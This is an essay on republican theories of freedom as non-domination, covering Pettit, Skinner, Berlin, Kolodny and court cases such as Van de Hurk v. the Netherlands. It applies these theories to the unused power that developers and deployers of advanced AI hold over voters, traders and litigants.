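# Unexercised power over elections, markets and courts: republican freedom and the control of advanced AI

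## What republicans mean by freedom, domination and a fair procedure

Republicanism, in present-day political philosophy, is the view that people are free only when nobody has uncontrolled power over them. It is unrelated to the US Republican Party. The historian Quentin Skinner traced the idea through Roman, English and American writers, and the philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to develop it into a theory for modern states and workplaces. Republicans hold that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them, because someone who could interfere at will already has power over what they do. The theory is relevant to advanced artificial intelligence because fairly few companies and governments control systems that voters, businesses and courts have begun to rely on. Even if those companies and governments never misuse their position, republicans would still ask whether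 the people who rely on the systems are free.

### The kindly master

The usual starting point is a slave whose master is kind. The master has a legal right to treat his slaves much as he pleases, and could whip one on a whim, but he mostly leaves them alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* shows why this case is awkward for anyone who defines freedom as the absence of interference. By that definition, the kind master's slaves are freer than a cruel master's, and a slave who learns to stay on his master's good side becomes freer as his skill improves, even though the master's legal powers haven't changed. One can grant that these slaves are better off than others and still doubt that they are freer, because they act only with their master's permission, which he can withdraw at any time.

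The same result holds for a whole colony. Suppose an empire has unlimited authority over one but rarely uses it. The colonists rebel, win, and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the empire ever did. If freedom is the absence of interference, independence has made them less free. Joseph Priestley, writing in 1769, thought the lightly governed American colonists were in servitude anyway, because a power that could compel them to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

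Republicans direct these examples at Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), which set the terms of the modern debate. Berlin defined negative freedom as the area within which a person can act without obstruction by others. He contrasted it with positive freedom, the wish to be one's own master, which he thought rulers had too often used to excuse coercing people in the name of their "real" selves. He accepted that people could have negative freedom even under a kindly master. A "liberal-minded despot" might leave his subjects a great deal of freedom, because who governs me is logically separate from how far government interferes with me. Berlin allowed that self-government may on the whole protect civil liberties better than other regimes do, but he thought this connection was not a necessary one.

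In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit replies with Berlin's own image of freedom as a set of open doors. If every door is open but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at his discretion, anyone who walks through does so because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this standby control, and concludes that a free choice needs open doors and no doorkeeper. He thinks both theories fit ordinary usage well enough, but prefers non-domination because it picks out something more demanding and more worth having.

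Skinner's *Liberty as Independence* starts from persons, whereas Pettit starts from choices. Skinner argues that before asking whether someone can act freely, we must ask whether they are a free person, meaning someone not subject to anyone else's arbitrary power. A free person can face a particular restriction without losing that status, while someone who faces no restrictions is still unfree if every choice they make depends partly on another's permission, even if tacit. Skinner's essay in the London Review of Books, *A Third Concept of Liberty*, gives the English history. Critics of the Crown in the early seventeenth century complained that if the king could override their rights whenever he judged it necessary, they held those rights "of grace" and not "of right". The dispute became a crisis in 1642, when Charles I made clear that he would veto Parliament's attempt to take control of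 the militia.

Skinner and Pettit differ on one point that matters for hidden forms of power. In that essay Skinner emphasizes awareness, arguing that people who know they live at another's mercy start to censor themselves, which narrows what they can do. On Pettit's account, people can be unfree without knowing it, so someone who learns only years later that another person could have interfered with them was unfree at the time.

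Critics since William Paley in 1785 have answered that non-domination is only an obscure name for secure non-interference. *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency* (Laborde, 2025) raises a different concern, that dependence was not the worst of what enslaved people suffered. Their owners bought, sold and killed them and stripped them of family and identity, and talk of benevolent masters may have helped to hide this. Laborde adds that everyone depends on the care of others, so the proper target is asymmetric and arbitrary power, not dependence as such. Both of Laborde's points seem right. The example of the kindly master isolates one wrong in slavery, and it does not imply that the position of an employee or a software customer is as grave as a slave's.

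### Interference, uncontrolled power and basic liberties

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, builds his definition from a single choice between options. Another agent interferes with the choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the idea with a bicycle. If I crush your bicycle, I remove the option of riding it. If I slash a tyre, I replace that option with a poorer one, riding after a repair. If you are credulous and I tell you that only idiots ride bicycles, I misrepresent it. Penalties work by replacement, since attaching a fine to an option turns it into a different one. A reward that you can turn down only adds an option, so Pettit does not count it as interference. Misrepresentation covers manipulation as well as lying, so someone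 can interfere with a choice purely by shaping what the chooser believes about it.

Domination is subjection to another agent's power to interfere "more or less at will". Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government, but who lets the worker speak at election time. The worker can speak only because the employer allows it. To dominate, the employer must know of this power, because people cannot use resources they do not know they have, but the worker need not know of it.

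Older texts call such power "arbitrary", but "uncontrolled" is clearer, because "arbitrary" has caused a good deal of confusion. Pettit separates an arbitrary power of interference, meaning a power that is unchecked, from a power of arbitrary interference, where "arbitrary" is a judgement on the acts, presumably that they are unjustified. Suppose a landlord can evict tenants at will but only ever evicts people who deserve it. None of the evictions is arbitrary in the everyday sense, but the landlord's power is arbitrary in Pettit's. The distinction lets us ask whether someone has dominating power before we have agreed on what justice requires. "Arbitrary" also doesn't mean unpredictable here. If it did, a slave would gain freedom by learning to read his master's moods.

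The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two republican accounts of what it takes to control such a power. On the procedural account, power is controlled when effective rules that everyone concerned knows about reliably constrain it. On the democratic account, which is Pettit's, the people subject to the power must themselves control it, directly or indirectly. Pettit imagines that Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. If she asks for the key tonight and Bob refuses, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. If a powerful body reliably follows rules in which its subjects had no say, those subjects could count as free on the procedural account but not on Pettit's.

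Domination of any choice may be somewhat bad, but for Pettit it becomes plainly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society. His examples include speaking and associating with others, moving house, managing one's own affairs, getting access to material resources and making contracts. One person's exercise of a basic liberty has to be compatible with everyone else's, so travelling under the rules of the road can be a basic liberty, but driving on whichever side one likes cannot. The list changes with technology and culture, so a Roman citizen's would look odd today, and there is no reason to think ours is final.

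Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to judge how much protection these liberties need. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from another's power to interfere. Because the test asks for good reason, a timid person who cringes before a harmless neighbour is still free, and a slave who defiantly fears nothing is still a slave. The test does not require perfect insulation, since some penalties are trivial and the prospect of disgrace is sometimes enough to restrain the powerful. It also allows unequal wealth and influence. Some people can own a private plane or speak on the mass media, though Pettit adds that free status may require limits on who controls those media.

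He presents the test as an intuitive criterion, to be applied by local standards. It works best on relationships in which one party can seriously harm the other. It is less clear how the test applies to an organisation that could affect millions of people slightly but none of them severely.

### Domination by states and by private parties

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Roman republicans had separate words for domination by the state, *imperium*, and domination by private parties, *dominium*. Despots and colonial powers are the standard examples of *imperium*. *Dominium* includes domination by slave-owners, by husbands in a society that gives them legal power over their wives, and by employers who can dismiss at will. The private party may be a corporation, because Pettit counts organised bodies as agents with wills of their own. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Cages without bars.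 Philip Pettit and freedom as non-domination* gives the recent example of a person who earns a living by publishing on a digital platform. The platform treats them well, but their income would collapse if it made a small change to its algorithm.

It is hard to prevent both kinds of domination at once, because protection against *dominium* takes laws and a state strong enough to enforce them, and such a state could itself dominate everyone. On Pettit's view, taxes and criminal laws interfere with people but need not dominate them if citizens share equally in an effective system of control over government, so republicans do not conclude that the state should be weak. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck" test for such a system. If the government decides to build a prison near my house, I should have good reason to think that the decision was bad luck, and that a properly working system would have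 produced it without any ill will towards me.

### Three kinds of procedural justice

The tough-luck test requires the losers to trust a procedure, so it matters what makes a procedure fair. Here, a fair procedure is a rule-governed way of reaching a binding result, such as an election or a trial, that gives the people it binds their due say or hearing. To explain how the fairness of a procedure relates to the fairness of its result, philosophers still use a distinction Rawls (1999) drew in *A Theory of Justice*. It depends on whether there is a standard for the right result independent of the procedure, and whether the procedure is certain to meet it.

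In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for a fair outcome, and the procedure always meets it. For example, several people who want to divide a cake equally have one of them cut it and take the last piece. The cutter, who wants as much cake as possible, cuts equal slices. Rawls thought perfect procedural justice was rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

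A criminal trial is Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is a conviction if and only if the defendant committed the offence. No rules of evidence can guarantee this result, so a court that follows every rule may still convict an innocent person.

In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for judging the outcome. If people freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. It is fair only because the bets actually took place. Almost any distribution could have resulted from fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't show that a distribution is fair. According to *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, the justice of the procedure depends on the justice of the outcome in the cake and trial cases, and the reverse is true in pure cases. Rawls hoped to treat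 the distribution of income as a pure case too, but only where the surrounding political and economic institutions were already just.

### Control of an advanced AI system

An advanced AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that software uses to turn a request into an answer or an action. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, sets these numbers by having the model learn from enormous quantities of text and other data and then rewarding some kinds of response over others. Decisions in training therefore shape how the model tends to handle a subject wherever people use it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them secret. The deployer, the organisation that offers the model to users, is often the developer itself. It adds standing instructions,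 which the model receives before the user's words and which users often cannot see. Whoever runs the service can also turn a customer away, limit what the customer gets, or substitute a different version of the model. One company may hold all of these powers, or several may divide them. Their uses range from openly refusing service to slanting answers in a way that no single user would notice.

Does such control amount to domination of the people who vote, trade and go to court with the help of these systems, even if the holder never uses it against them? If it does, could fair outcomes make up for it? The example of the kindly master suggests they could not, since good treatment left the slave as unfree as before. Rawls's example of a trial gives some support to the opposite answer, because an innocent defendant has a strong interest in being acquitted, whatever one thinks of the court.

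## How power that is never used can make someone unfree

The example of the kindly master illustrates what republicans believe, but anyone who thinks his slaves are free enough will want an argument. Pettit argues that Berlin's objection to an older theory of freedom, which Thomas Hobbes held in the seventeenth century, also applies to Berlin's own theory.

### Adapting and flattering

Berlin argued that freedom depends on every option in a choice, including those the chooser does not want. Hobbes thought that people were free in a choice if nothing stopped them from doing what they wanted, so an obstacle to an option they didn't want made no difference. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by changing his wishes. If a prisoner who longs to leave his cell teaches himself to prefer staying, nothing stops him from doing what he wants, and he is free by Hobbes's definition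 although the door is still locked. Pettit calls this objection devastating.

Pettit uses the doorkeeper to raise a similar objection to Berlin. Suppose the keeper dislikes me and plans to shut one of the doors. I laugh at his jokes and run his errands until he warms to me and leaves the door open. If freedom requires only that the doors be open, I have freed myself by flattering him. Pettit thinks this is as absurd as the prisoner freeing himself by learning to like his cell.

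1. A prisoner cannot become free just by coming to prefer prison.
2. So people are free in a choice only if each option would be open whichever one they preferred.
3. Nobody can become free just by winning the favour of someone who could close an option.
4. So people are free in a choice only if each option would also stay open whatever that other person preferred.
5. If someone can close an option at will, it would not stay open whatever they preferred. The chooser is therefore unfree, even if the holder of the power never uses it.

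Symbols make it easier to compare the three theories. Let O be the set of options in a choice, and W the set of things the holder might want, keeping fixed the holder's resources and the surrounding laws. Write N(o, w) for the claim that the chooser could take option o without interference if the holder wanted w. Let o₀ be the option the chooser actually prefers, and w₀ what the holder actually wants. The chooser is free

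- for Hobbes, if N(o₀, w₀);
- for Berlin, if N(o, w₀) for every o in O;
- for Pettit, if N(o, w) for every o in O and every w in W.

Adapting changes o₀ and flattering changes w₀. Neither term appears in Pettit's condition, so neither tactic can help to satisfy it. This condition, the robustness test, requires that an option stay open even if the holder came to want it closed. The line for Hobbes is a simplification, since he also counted natural obstacles and thought that only outright prevention took freedom away. Pettit's line is also simplified, because he is concerned only with holders who can interfere with little or no difficulty or danger. Interference that would be very difficult or dangerous for the holder doesn't count against N. Otherwise, anyone willing to go to prison for assault would make everyone within reach unfree.

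The third step is the one to resist, because adapting and flattering are not quite alike. If I win over the keeper, he leaves open a door he would otherwise have shut, whereas a prisoner who learns to love his cell still cannot leave it. So a critic can accept everything Berlin said about the prisoner and still hold that flattery, when it works, gives me an option I would otherwise have lacked. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of the non-interference theory, think they can also take account of what I give up by flattering the keeper and how long the effects will last, without becoming republicans.

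### Carter and Kramer on probability

*The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* (Carter and Shnayderman 2018) sets out the reply that Carter and Kramer developed in earlier work. According to this reply, republicans have been attacking a theory hardly anyone holds, on which only actual interference reduces freedom. On a sensible non-interference theory, freedom also depends on what would happen if people acted differently.

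It does so partly by asking which actions a person can perform together. *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci 2023) gives the example of a highwayman who demands your money or your life. You are still free to keep either one, but not both. Similarly, I can walk through the keeper's door or insult the keeper, but I can't do both. A slave who has to keep her master happy has lost a great many such combinations, so she is much less free than she would otherwise be, even if he never uses force against her.

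For each thing a person might do, Carter and Kramer also ask how likely someone would be to interfere if she tried it, and they weight the possible interference by that probability. Even a kind master may have a bad mood, sell his slave or die, so his slave runs more risk of interference than someone with no master. Carter and Shnayderman allow one exception, which they regard as wildly unrealistic. If a master were extremely unlikely ever to interfere, whatever the slave did, and extremely unlikely to sell her or to die without having arranged for her release, she could be virtually as free as anyone else. Still, as Goldwater observes, allowing this exception makes the slave's unfreedom depend on how her master is likely to behave, whereas Pettit thinks that being a slave is enough to make her unfree.

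Kramer's best-known example comes as close as possible to the exception. As Boccacci retells it, a giant is born in a village, so strong and clever that she could subject everyone else to her will. She loathes the idea and moves to distant hills to avoid meeting the villagers, so the chance that she will ever restrain anyone is effectively zero. Kramer finds it hard to believe that she makes the villagers unfree. He concludes that the probable use of power reduces freedom, and that merely having it does not.

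Boccacci also quotes a case by the philosopher de Bruin that raises the same question. Sue can reach her flat only by lift. In one version, Tania stands in front of the button. She is strong enough to keep Sue out, and no law restrains her because the country is in anarchy, but she always steps aside. In the other version, there is no Tania. If only probable interference matters, Sue is equally free in both. Many people will feel that Tania makes a difference, but have no such feeling about the giant in the hills. Perhaps this is because Tania has put herself in Sue's way. But we may also not really believe that she will always step aside, in which case our reaction depends on probability after all.

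The probability view also has awkward results. Boccacci discusses Harbour's argument about a slave whose master rarely asks anything of her and gives her plenty of resources to use as she likes. She has no skills that would earn her a living, so if he released her she would be destitute, and other people would interfere with her constantly. If we count the things she can do, she is freer as a slave. Boccacci accepts that domination need not reduce the amount of freedom someone has, but argues that it reduces the value of that freedom. On this view, republicans are right to object to the master's power, but not because it leaves the slave with less freedom. That may be enough for people who mainly want to know whether the master's power is objectionable.

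### Two market traders

An invented example shows where the two views differ. Anna and Ben are traders in different towns, and each needs a pitch in a market square every week. The man who owns Anna's square may turn traders away for any reason or none. He likes Anna, and whatever she says or does, the chance that he will turn her away in a given week is only 1 in 1,000. The woman who owns Ben's square can't stand him, but the law in his town entitles him to a pitch unless he has broken a published rule. If she turns him away without cause, a court will make her readmit him, compensate him and pay a heavy fine. She is so spiteful that there is still a 1 in 50 chance each week that she will do it.

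Over fifty weeks, Anna can expect 0.05 refusals and Ben can expect one. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one refusal is about 5% for Anna and about 64% for Ben. Carter and Kramer would therefore say that Anna is freer to trade. By the robustness test, Ben is freer, because his owner already wants him gone and still can't refuse him at will, whereas Anna's owner would get rid of her if he came to want her gone, without consequences for himself.

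Let P(w) be the chance that the holder wants w, and P(I | w) the chance of interference if so. On the probability view, freedom depends on the average chance of interference, which is the sum of P(w) × P(I | w) over everything the holder might want. The robustness test roughly uses the largest value of P(I | w), however small P(w) may be. Suppose that Anna's owner would never refuse her while he likes her and always would if he stopped. Then the 1 in 1,000 is the chance that he has turned against her that week, and the largest value is 1. For Ben, the largest value is 1 in 50, assuming that his owner could not dislike him any more than she does. This is only a gloss on Pettit, who doesn't define domination by any probability. He thinks it matters that Anna's owner can refuse her at will.

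A defender of the probability view can point out that Ben loses a day's trade about once a year, and that compensation doesn't give him back that time. If Anna's risk really is 1 in 1,000 whatever she does, she has no reason to fear speaking freely. The defender can add that few real owners are like hers. When nobody checks a power, the risk usually rises if the weaker party becomes a nuisance, and the probability view counts that as a loss of freedom. Carter and Shnayderman report that Kramer thinks the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop people from accumulating the power to oppress. In practice, then, he would often support the same checks as Pettit.

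Republicans have to say that Ben, whose owner turns him away about once a year, is freer in this respect than Anna, whose owner will probably never do so. Pettit seems willing to accept this. He writes that free persons may differ in how much crime they suffer, provided that the system of protection benefits them equally. In *Domination and Subordination*, he adds that likely interference is a concern in its own right, alongside power. So a republican can agree that Ben has more to worry about this week and still maintain that Anna has a complaint he lacks. The fine in Ben's town may also be too light if a spiteful owner keeps paying it. In that case, his owner partly dominates him too, and the contrast with Anna is less sharp.

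Most people who were certain of these figures would probably rather be Anna. This shows that non-domination can't be the only thing worth wanting from a market, but it doesn't refute the republicans, who never denied that a kind master is better than a cruel one. Their best practical point is that nobody in Anna's position could be certain of the figures. Her 1 in 1,000 is an estimate of another person's character, and if he has never used his power, there is little evidence about what would lead him to use it. Ben's figure is more dependable because it is based on an owner who already wants him out.

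### When domination seems to be everywhere

If an unused power is enough for domination, domination may be far too common. Strong people could overpower weak ones, persuasive people could talk the gullible out of their savings, and a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "cheap domination": if domination is an unavoidable part of social life, there is little point in complaining about it.

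Carter and Shnayderman illustrate the point with the example of Mark, who is about to take a nap. His wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife once he is asleep. If the mere possibility of interference removes freedom, Mark isn't free to do anything that his death would prevent, so he isn't free to do anything at all. He also wouldn't become less free if she picked up the knife, since he would have no freedom left to lose. Carter and Shnayderman are mainly arguing against Christian List and Laura Valentini's theory of freedom as independence, which requires the robust absence of all constraints, whether or not anyone controls them. Pettit can reply, as List and Valentini cannot, that Mark's wife would go to prison, so she cannot kill him with impunity and doesn't have uncontrolled power over him.

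Carter and Shnayderman think that this answer fails in one case. A group could always take over the state itself, and then no law would restrain it. If that possibility is enough to make people unfree, nobody is free even in a well-run republic. They also borrow Kramer's point that the possibility of someone acquiring such power is always a matter of degree.

Pettit replies that interference being possible *for* an agent is different from it being possible *that* some agent will become able to interfere. If an agent already has the means to interfere with you if they choose, you are under their power, whether or not they are likely to use it. If somebody might one day acquire those means, you have reason to worry in proportion to how probable that is, but you are not yet under anyone's power. So Pettit agrees with Kramer about powers that nobody has yet, but disagrees about powers that somebody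 already has. He gives the same reply to Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), which argues that groups of citizens could always combine to dominate any individual citizen.

This deals with the imaginary coup, although the line is not always easy to draw. For example, an officer who has the troops and the plan, and lacks only an excuse, is hard to place on either side.

Another worry is that the robustness test treats people alike even when they face very different risks of interference. Carter and Shnayderman compare two people living under the Patriot Act, a US counter-terrorism law. Joe is a white, Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota. Musa is a devout young Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. The law gives officials the same powers over both men, but officials are much more likely to use those powers against Musa.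 Carter and Shnayderman think a theory of freedom should account for this difference, and that a theory based only on whether interference is possible can't. The political scientist Ian Shapiro makes a similar point about a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to attack only the black children.

Pettit's theory does allow for degrees. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* lists several ways one person's power over another can vary, including how easy, how safe and how congenial it is for them to interfere. The last of these would let Pettit say that the bully dominates the black children more than the white ones. But it also seems to make domination depend on the power holder's character again, and it is not obvious why a bully's racism should increase domination if a master's kindness doesn't reduce it.

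### Four ways to narrow the idea

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman's remedy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is to count people as dominating others only when they actually interfere arbitrarily or try to. Nurses and gentle giants then don't dominate anyone, but the theory also no longer covers many of the people it was meant to help. Victoria Costa replies that a wife who avoids her husband's interference by placating him, or by keeping out of his way, would no longer count as dominated. As in the flattery argument, her success in managing her husband would be treated as proof that she has nothing to complain of.

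Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, looks for a position between two views of domination, using the example of a man with a gun in a park at dusk. If the capacity to interfere is enough by itself, he dominates everyone he could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, domination is no longer distinct from interference. Gädeke rejects both answers and thinks the problem comes from considering the man and his victim in isolation.

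Her solution is to separate opportunistic power from robust power. The mugger's power is opportunistic if it depends on catching someone alone and disappears when a passer-by turns up and calls the police. Robust power has social rules or customs behind it. In a traditional marriage, for example, a husband's greater strength gives him lasting power over his wife because the law makes her economically dependent on him and does not punish him for using force. For Gädeke, only people with robust power can dominate others. An ordinary mugger therefore does not dominate his victim, though a man who attacks a woman in a society that excuses such attacks may well do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a man just escaped from slavery who mugs an elderly slave-owner and could beat him to death if he refused to hand over his money. It would be strange to say that the escaped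 man dominates the owner, even though he briefly has him at his mercy.

Pettit disagrees, maintaining that a mugger dominates, if only briefly, and that a lucky opportunity differs from a lasting advantage only in degree. Part of the dispute is about how to use the word "dominate". But Gädeke's version could exclude some important cases. No law or custom supports the power of Kramer's giant, so it is not robust in Gädeke's sense. It isn't opportunistic either, because no passer-by could stop her. Someone whose power rests on sheer capability would be hard to classify this way, at least until society had adjusted to that power.

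Frank Lovett, another republican, asks whether the weaker party can safely ignore the stronger. In Lovett's view, people dominate only those who have to take them into account when deciding what to do. A patient can ignore a nurse who would be prosecuted for hurting them, so the nurse does not dominate the patient. This test works well where a penalty makes the stronger party safe to ignore. But suppose there is no penalty and the stronger party is merely very unlikely to act. If the weaker party can ignore them for that reason, Lovett's test amounts to the probability view. If not, the gentle giant still dominates the villagers.

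Hidden power raises a further difficulty. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, discusses a case by the philosopher Gerald Gaus. An ex-Soviet general in Ukraine secretly keeps a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s, maintaining them as a hobby. He never thinks of firing them, and he gives them up at the end of the decade. Gaus grants that he himself was less secure during those years than he thought, but finds it absurd that he was less free, or that he became freer on the day the general gave up the missiles. Gaus seems to be right on Lovett's account, because nobody had any dealings with the general or adjusted their plans to him.

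Bryan disagrees and accepts the conclusion that Gaus thought absurd. People could ignore the general only because they didn't know about him, and if they had known, they would have had reason to act differently. Bryan sees having to pay attention to a power-holder as a common symptom of domination but not part of what domination is, since a manipulator can shape someone's options without the victim ever learning that the manipulator exists. For Bryan, possible interference counts only if an agent could do it intentionally, it threatens a person's standing as a citizen, and it could happen without a drastic change in human nature or society. The general's missiles meet all three conditions. Bryan argues that the case shows that nobody was supervising the weapons, and that the robustness test is useful because it exposes such gaps in a society's protections.

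This seems to be the most consistent position for a republican. Since Pettit says that people can be unfree without knowing it, he has no good reason to exempt the general. But the position implies that people can lose and regain their freedom without noticing any difference in their lives, and readers who share Gaus's reaction will find that unacceptable.

### What the holder has to know

Pettit also limits domination by requiring that the holder of a power know about it. His 2026 paper says that people who are unaware of their means to interfere have a material power of interfering but not a power of interference. Gädeke gives the example of someone who walks through the park without knowing that there is a gun in his bag. He dominates nobody. On Pettit's account, a gunman who hasn't yet noticed you at the far end of the park doesn't dominate you either, even if he has missed you only because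 you took care to stay out of sight.

The condition considerably reduces the number of dominators, but Niko Kolodny, whose book *The Pecking Order* (2023) is the most sustained recent criticism of the republican view, has two objections to it. The first is that a holder's ignorance is hardly an external constraint, and the second is that holders are likely to discover such powers. Pettit thinks the first objection is irrelevant. He grants that people may discover their powers, but takes this to mean only that domination is likely to begin, not that it already exists.

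Pettit's condition still has some odd consequences. If the man looks in his bag, everyone he can see nearby becomes less free, although only his knowledge has changed. It is also unclear how specific the knowledge has to be. The mugger must have noticed you in particular, but Gaus's general has never heard of most of the people his missiles could kill, and it would be strange if that meant he did not dominate them. Knowing in general terms what he can do, and roughly to whom, ought to be enough. Read strictly, the condition also implies that a large organisation does not dominate its customers until somebody there works out what it could do to them. An organisation that suspects the answer and prefers not to find out is a harder case, and it would be perverse if deliberate ignorance left its customers free.

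### Kolodny on inferiority

Kolodny thinks republicans have noticed a real wrong but described it badly. In his view, having a master is bad because it places one person beneath another in a social hierarchy, which he calls subordination. He suggests that our dislike of subordination goes back to the pecking orders of other social animals, which human self-consciousness has transformed.

As Pettit explains the theory, one person can subordinate another by having power over them, by having more power than they do over third parties, or by being held in higher regard without having earned it. Subordination therefore covers some cases that domination leaves out. Unlike domination, it requires the stronger person to use or endorse their advantage, or the weaker one to submit to it, for example by showing fear or gratitude. It also requires both to be individual human beings with some genuine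 relationship. Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to call a person inferior to a collective body.

Not every hierarchy is objectionable. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) lists some factors that Kolodny thinks can temper one. The hierarchy may last for only one encounter. It may be limited to one setting, like a flight attendant's authority over passengers, or to certain kinds of instruction, like a teacher's over students. Or the person lower down may be able to leave. Slavery has none of these features. The gentle giant's relation to the villagers isn't even a candidate for an objectionable hierarchy, since she has withdrawn from them and makes no use of her advantage.

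Kolodny objects that the concept of domination includes too much, because the will of any person or group can dominate and the mere possibility of interference is enough. Icardi replies that this criticism fits Pettit better than Gädeke. On Gädeke's account, only power backed by social structures can dominate, so a chance encounter with a mugger doesn't count, and domination looks much like an untempered hierarchy. Icardi thinks this account even has an advantage, because it can explain how a society disempowers people who have no identifiable superior.

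Pettit defends his own version by denying that words like "mastery" and "servitude" refer mainly to rank. A master is someone with power over others, and Pettit thinks people who live under one will complain first about being vulnerable to him and only then about ranking below him. To the charge that republicans worry about imaginary worlds, he answers with his distinction between the two kinds of possibility. A slave is complaining about an ability her master has now, the ability to interfere with her. Kolodny accepts, in another passage, that having power over people depends partly on what one can do to them. Still, Pettit is more conciliatory than Kolodny. He quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", and concludes that domination and subordination are separate complaints that happen to share their clearest examples.

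Pettit also points out that subordination depends on people's attitudes in a way that domination doesn't. A master could presumably end it by refusing to use or endorse his power, and a slave could end it by refusing to submit, even if the law still let him whip her. This resembles the prisoner who frees himself by learning to like his cell. Kolodny can fairly answer that he never offered subordination as a theory of freedom. But if the slave's defiance ends her subordination and leaves her just as exposed to the whip, he needs to explain what is still wrong with her position. He does allow that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, though he thinks inferiority is the more obvious wrong.

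The theories differ most over organisations. Pettit agrees that nobody can be a company's or a state's inferior, but he thinks both can dominate people. Kolodny also accepts that a state has a will and can dominate. But on his theory, a person who depends on a company can be subordinate only to other people, such as those who run it, and only if they have a genuine relationship with that person.

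## How power over a procedure affects the people bound by its result

Ben can keep trading because, if the owner of his market turned him away, a court would make the owner readmit him. Suppose a minister in his country can annul any court judgment but has never done so. The minister owns no market and may never deal with Ben. But even if Ben won his case, he would get his pitch back only if the minister let the judgment stand. He would then depend on the minister's restraint, much as Anna depends on the restraint of the owner of her market.

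### From persons to procedures

Pettit assumes that domination matters only because of what it does to individual people, so when someone has power over an election or a trial, the people with a complaint are those who have to live with the results. Saying that a procedure is subject to someone's power is shorthand for saying that they can change, block or replace its results more or less at will, or do the same to the votes, evidence or rules behind those results.

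Some results interfere with people directly. If a court orders me to pay damages, whoever can rewrite the order can decide what I pay. Other results protect people from someone else, as the court protects Ben from his owner and elections protect citizens from their government. Someone who can cancel that protection does not need to interfere with Ben directly, because the owner will.

Kolodny makes a similar argument against Pettit. If the people can check the state, he argues, they can also persecute anyone they like by lifting the check and letting the state interfere. Pettit replies that the people can act together only on the plans their constitution gives them, and that it gives them no plan for ceasing to check the state. That reply doesn't apply to the minister, who is one person and could lift the check tomorrow. So the argument seems sound for a single holder of power, even though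 Pettit rejects it for the people as a whole. But it works only if somebody is waiting to interfere. If Ben's owner were as fond of him as Anna's owner is of her, annulling the judgment would make no immediate difference to Ben.

An appeal court's power to overturn a judgment is not of this kind, because the court has to follow rules and hear both sides, which makes its power part of the procedure. A head of state's power to pardon is harder to classify. It can undo a conviction at will, but it leaves the convict no worse off than the court did, so it looks more like an offer than interference. Even so, a defendant who expects to need a pardon has good reason to flatter the head of state. Below, an outsider is someone who can change a result at will and whose power is not controlled by the people bound by that result.

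### A minister who could block a judgment

The Netherlands had a minister like Ben's until 1994, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994) describes. Cornelis van de Hurk, a dairy farmer, wanted to produce more milk without paying a levy. The Minister of Agriculture refused, so he appealed to the Industrial Appeals Tribunal, whose judges held office for life. The tribunal ruled against him in 1989 because the 79,200 guilders he had invested in new cow stands was less than the rules required. But a 1954 law let the government decide that a judgment of the tribunal should not be followed if it thought the consequences would be against the general interest. In practice this power belonged to the minister, van de Hurk's opponent in the case, though no minister had ever used it.

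The farmer argued that the power had influenced the tribunal anyway, since no more than 2% of dairy farmers' appeals under the levy rules had succeeded. The Court found no sign of this, but still held, by six votes to three, that the Netherlands had violated his right to have a tribunal decide his case. It reasoned that a body is a tribunal only if it can give a binding decision that no authority outside the courts can alter to a party's detriment. The government called the minister's power a dead letter, and the Court answered that nothing had prevented the minister from using it. The government also pointed out that the minister could block only the consequences of a judgment, not its reasoning, but the Court thought the consequences were what mattered to a litigant.

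An outsider can also have power over the people who run a procedure. In the 1990s, some criminal trials in Scotland were heard by temporary sheriffs, judges whom the government appointed for one year at a time. According to a digest of the case *Starrs v Ruxton*, the government could also dismiss them during the year, but it scarcely ever did, because it could wait and not renew the appointment. The Advocate-General for Scotland told the House of Commons that the court had found that such a trial was not a fair hearing, because the judge's tenure was too insecure (Hansard, 2000). The ruling led the Scottish government to stop using temporary sheriffs.

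The judges were interpreting a human rights treaty, and their rulings don't settle what freedom is. But they had no theory of domination to defend, and they still found the procedure defective because of a power that its holder had rarely or never used.

### Corralling, discriminatory and discretionary power

An outsider's power over a procedure has the widest effect when the procedure restrains the state. Pettit describes three powers by which a state could dominate its citizens, and he thinks people can remove each one by acting together under a constitution.

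Corralling power is the power to force people to live in a state's territory or to stop them from leaving. Everyone has to live under some state, but Pettit attributes this to history rather than to any particular state's power. A constitutional right to leave removes most of the corralling power a state does have, although other countries may still refuse to let people in.

A state has discriminatory power if it can treat individuals as it likes, without having to treat like cases alike. The usual remedy is the rule of law, which requires laws to be general, stable and public, and officials to interpret them the same way for everyone. Pettit adds that these constraints may work only if judges are independent of the rest of the government.

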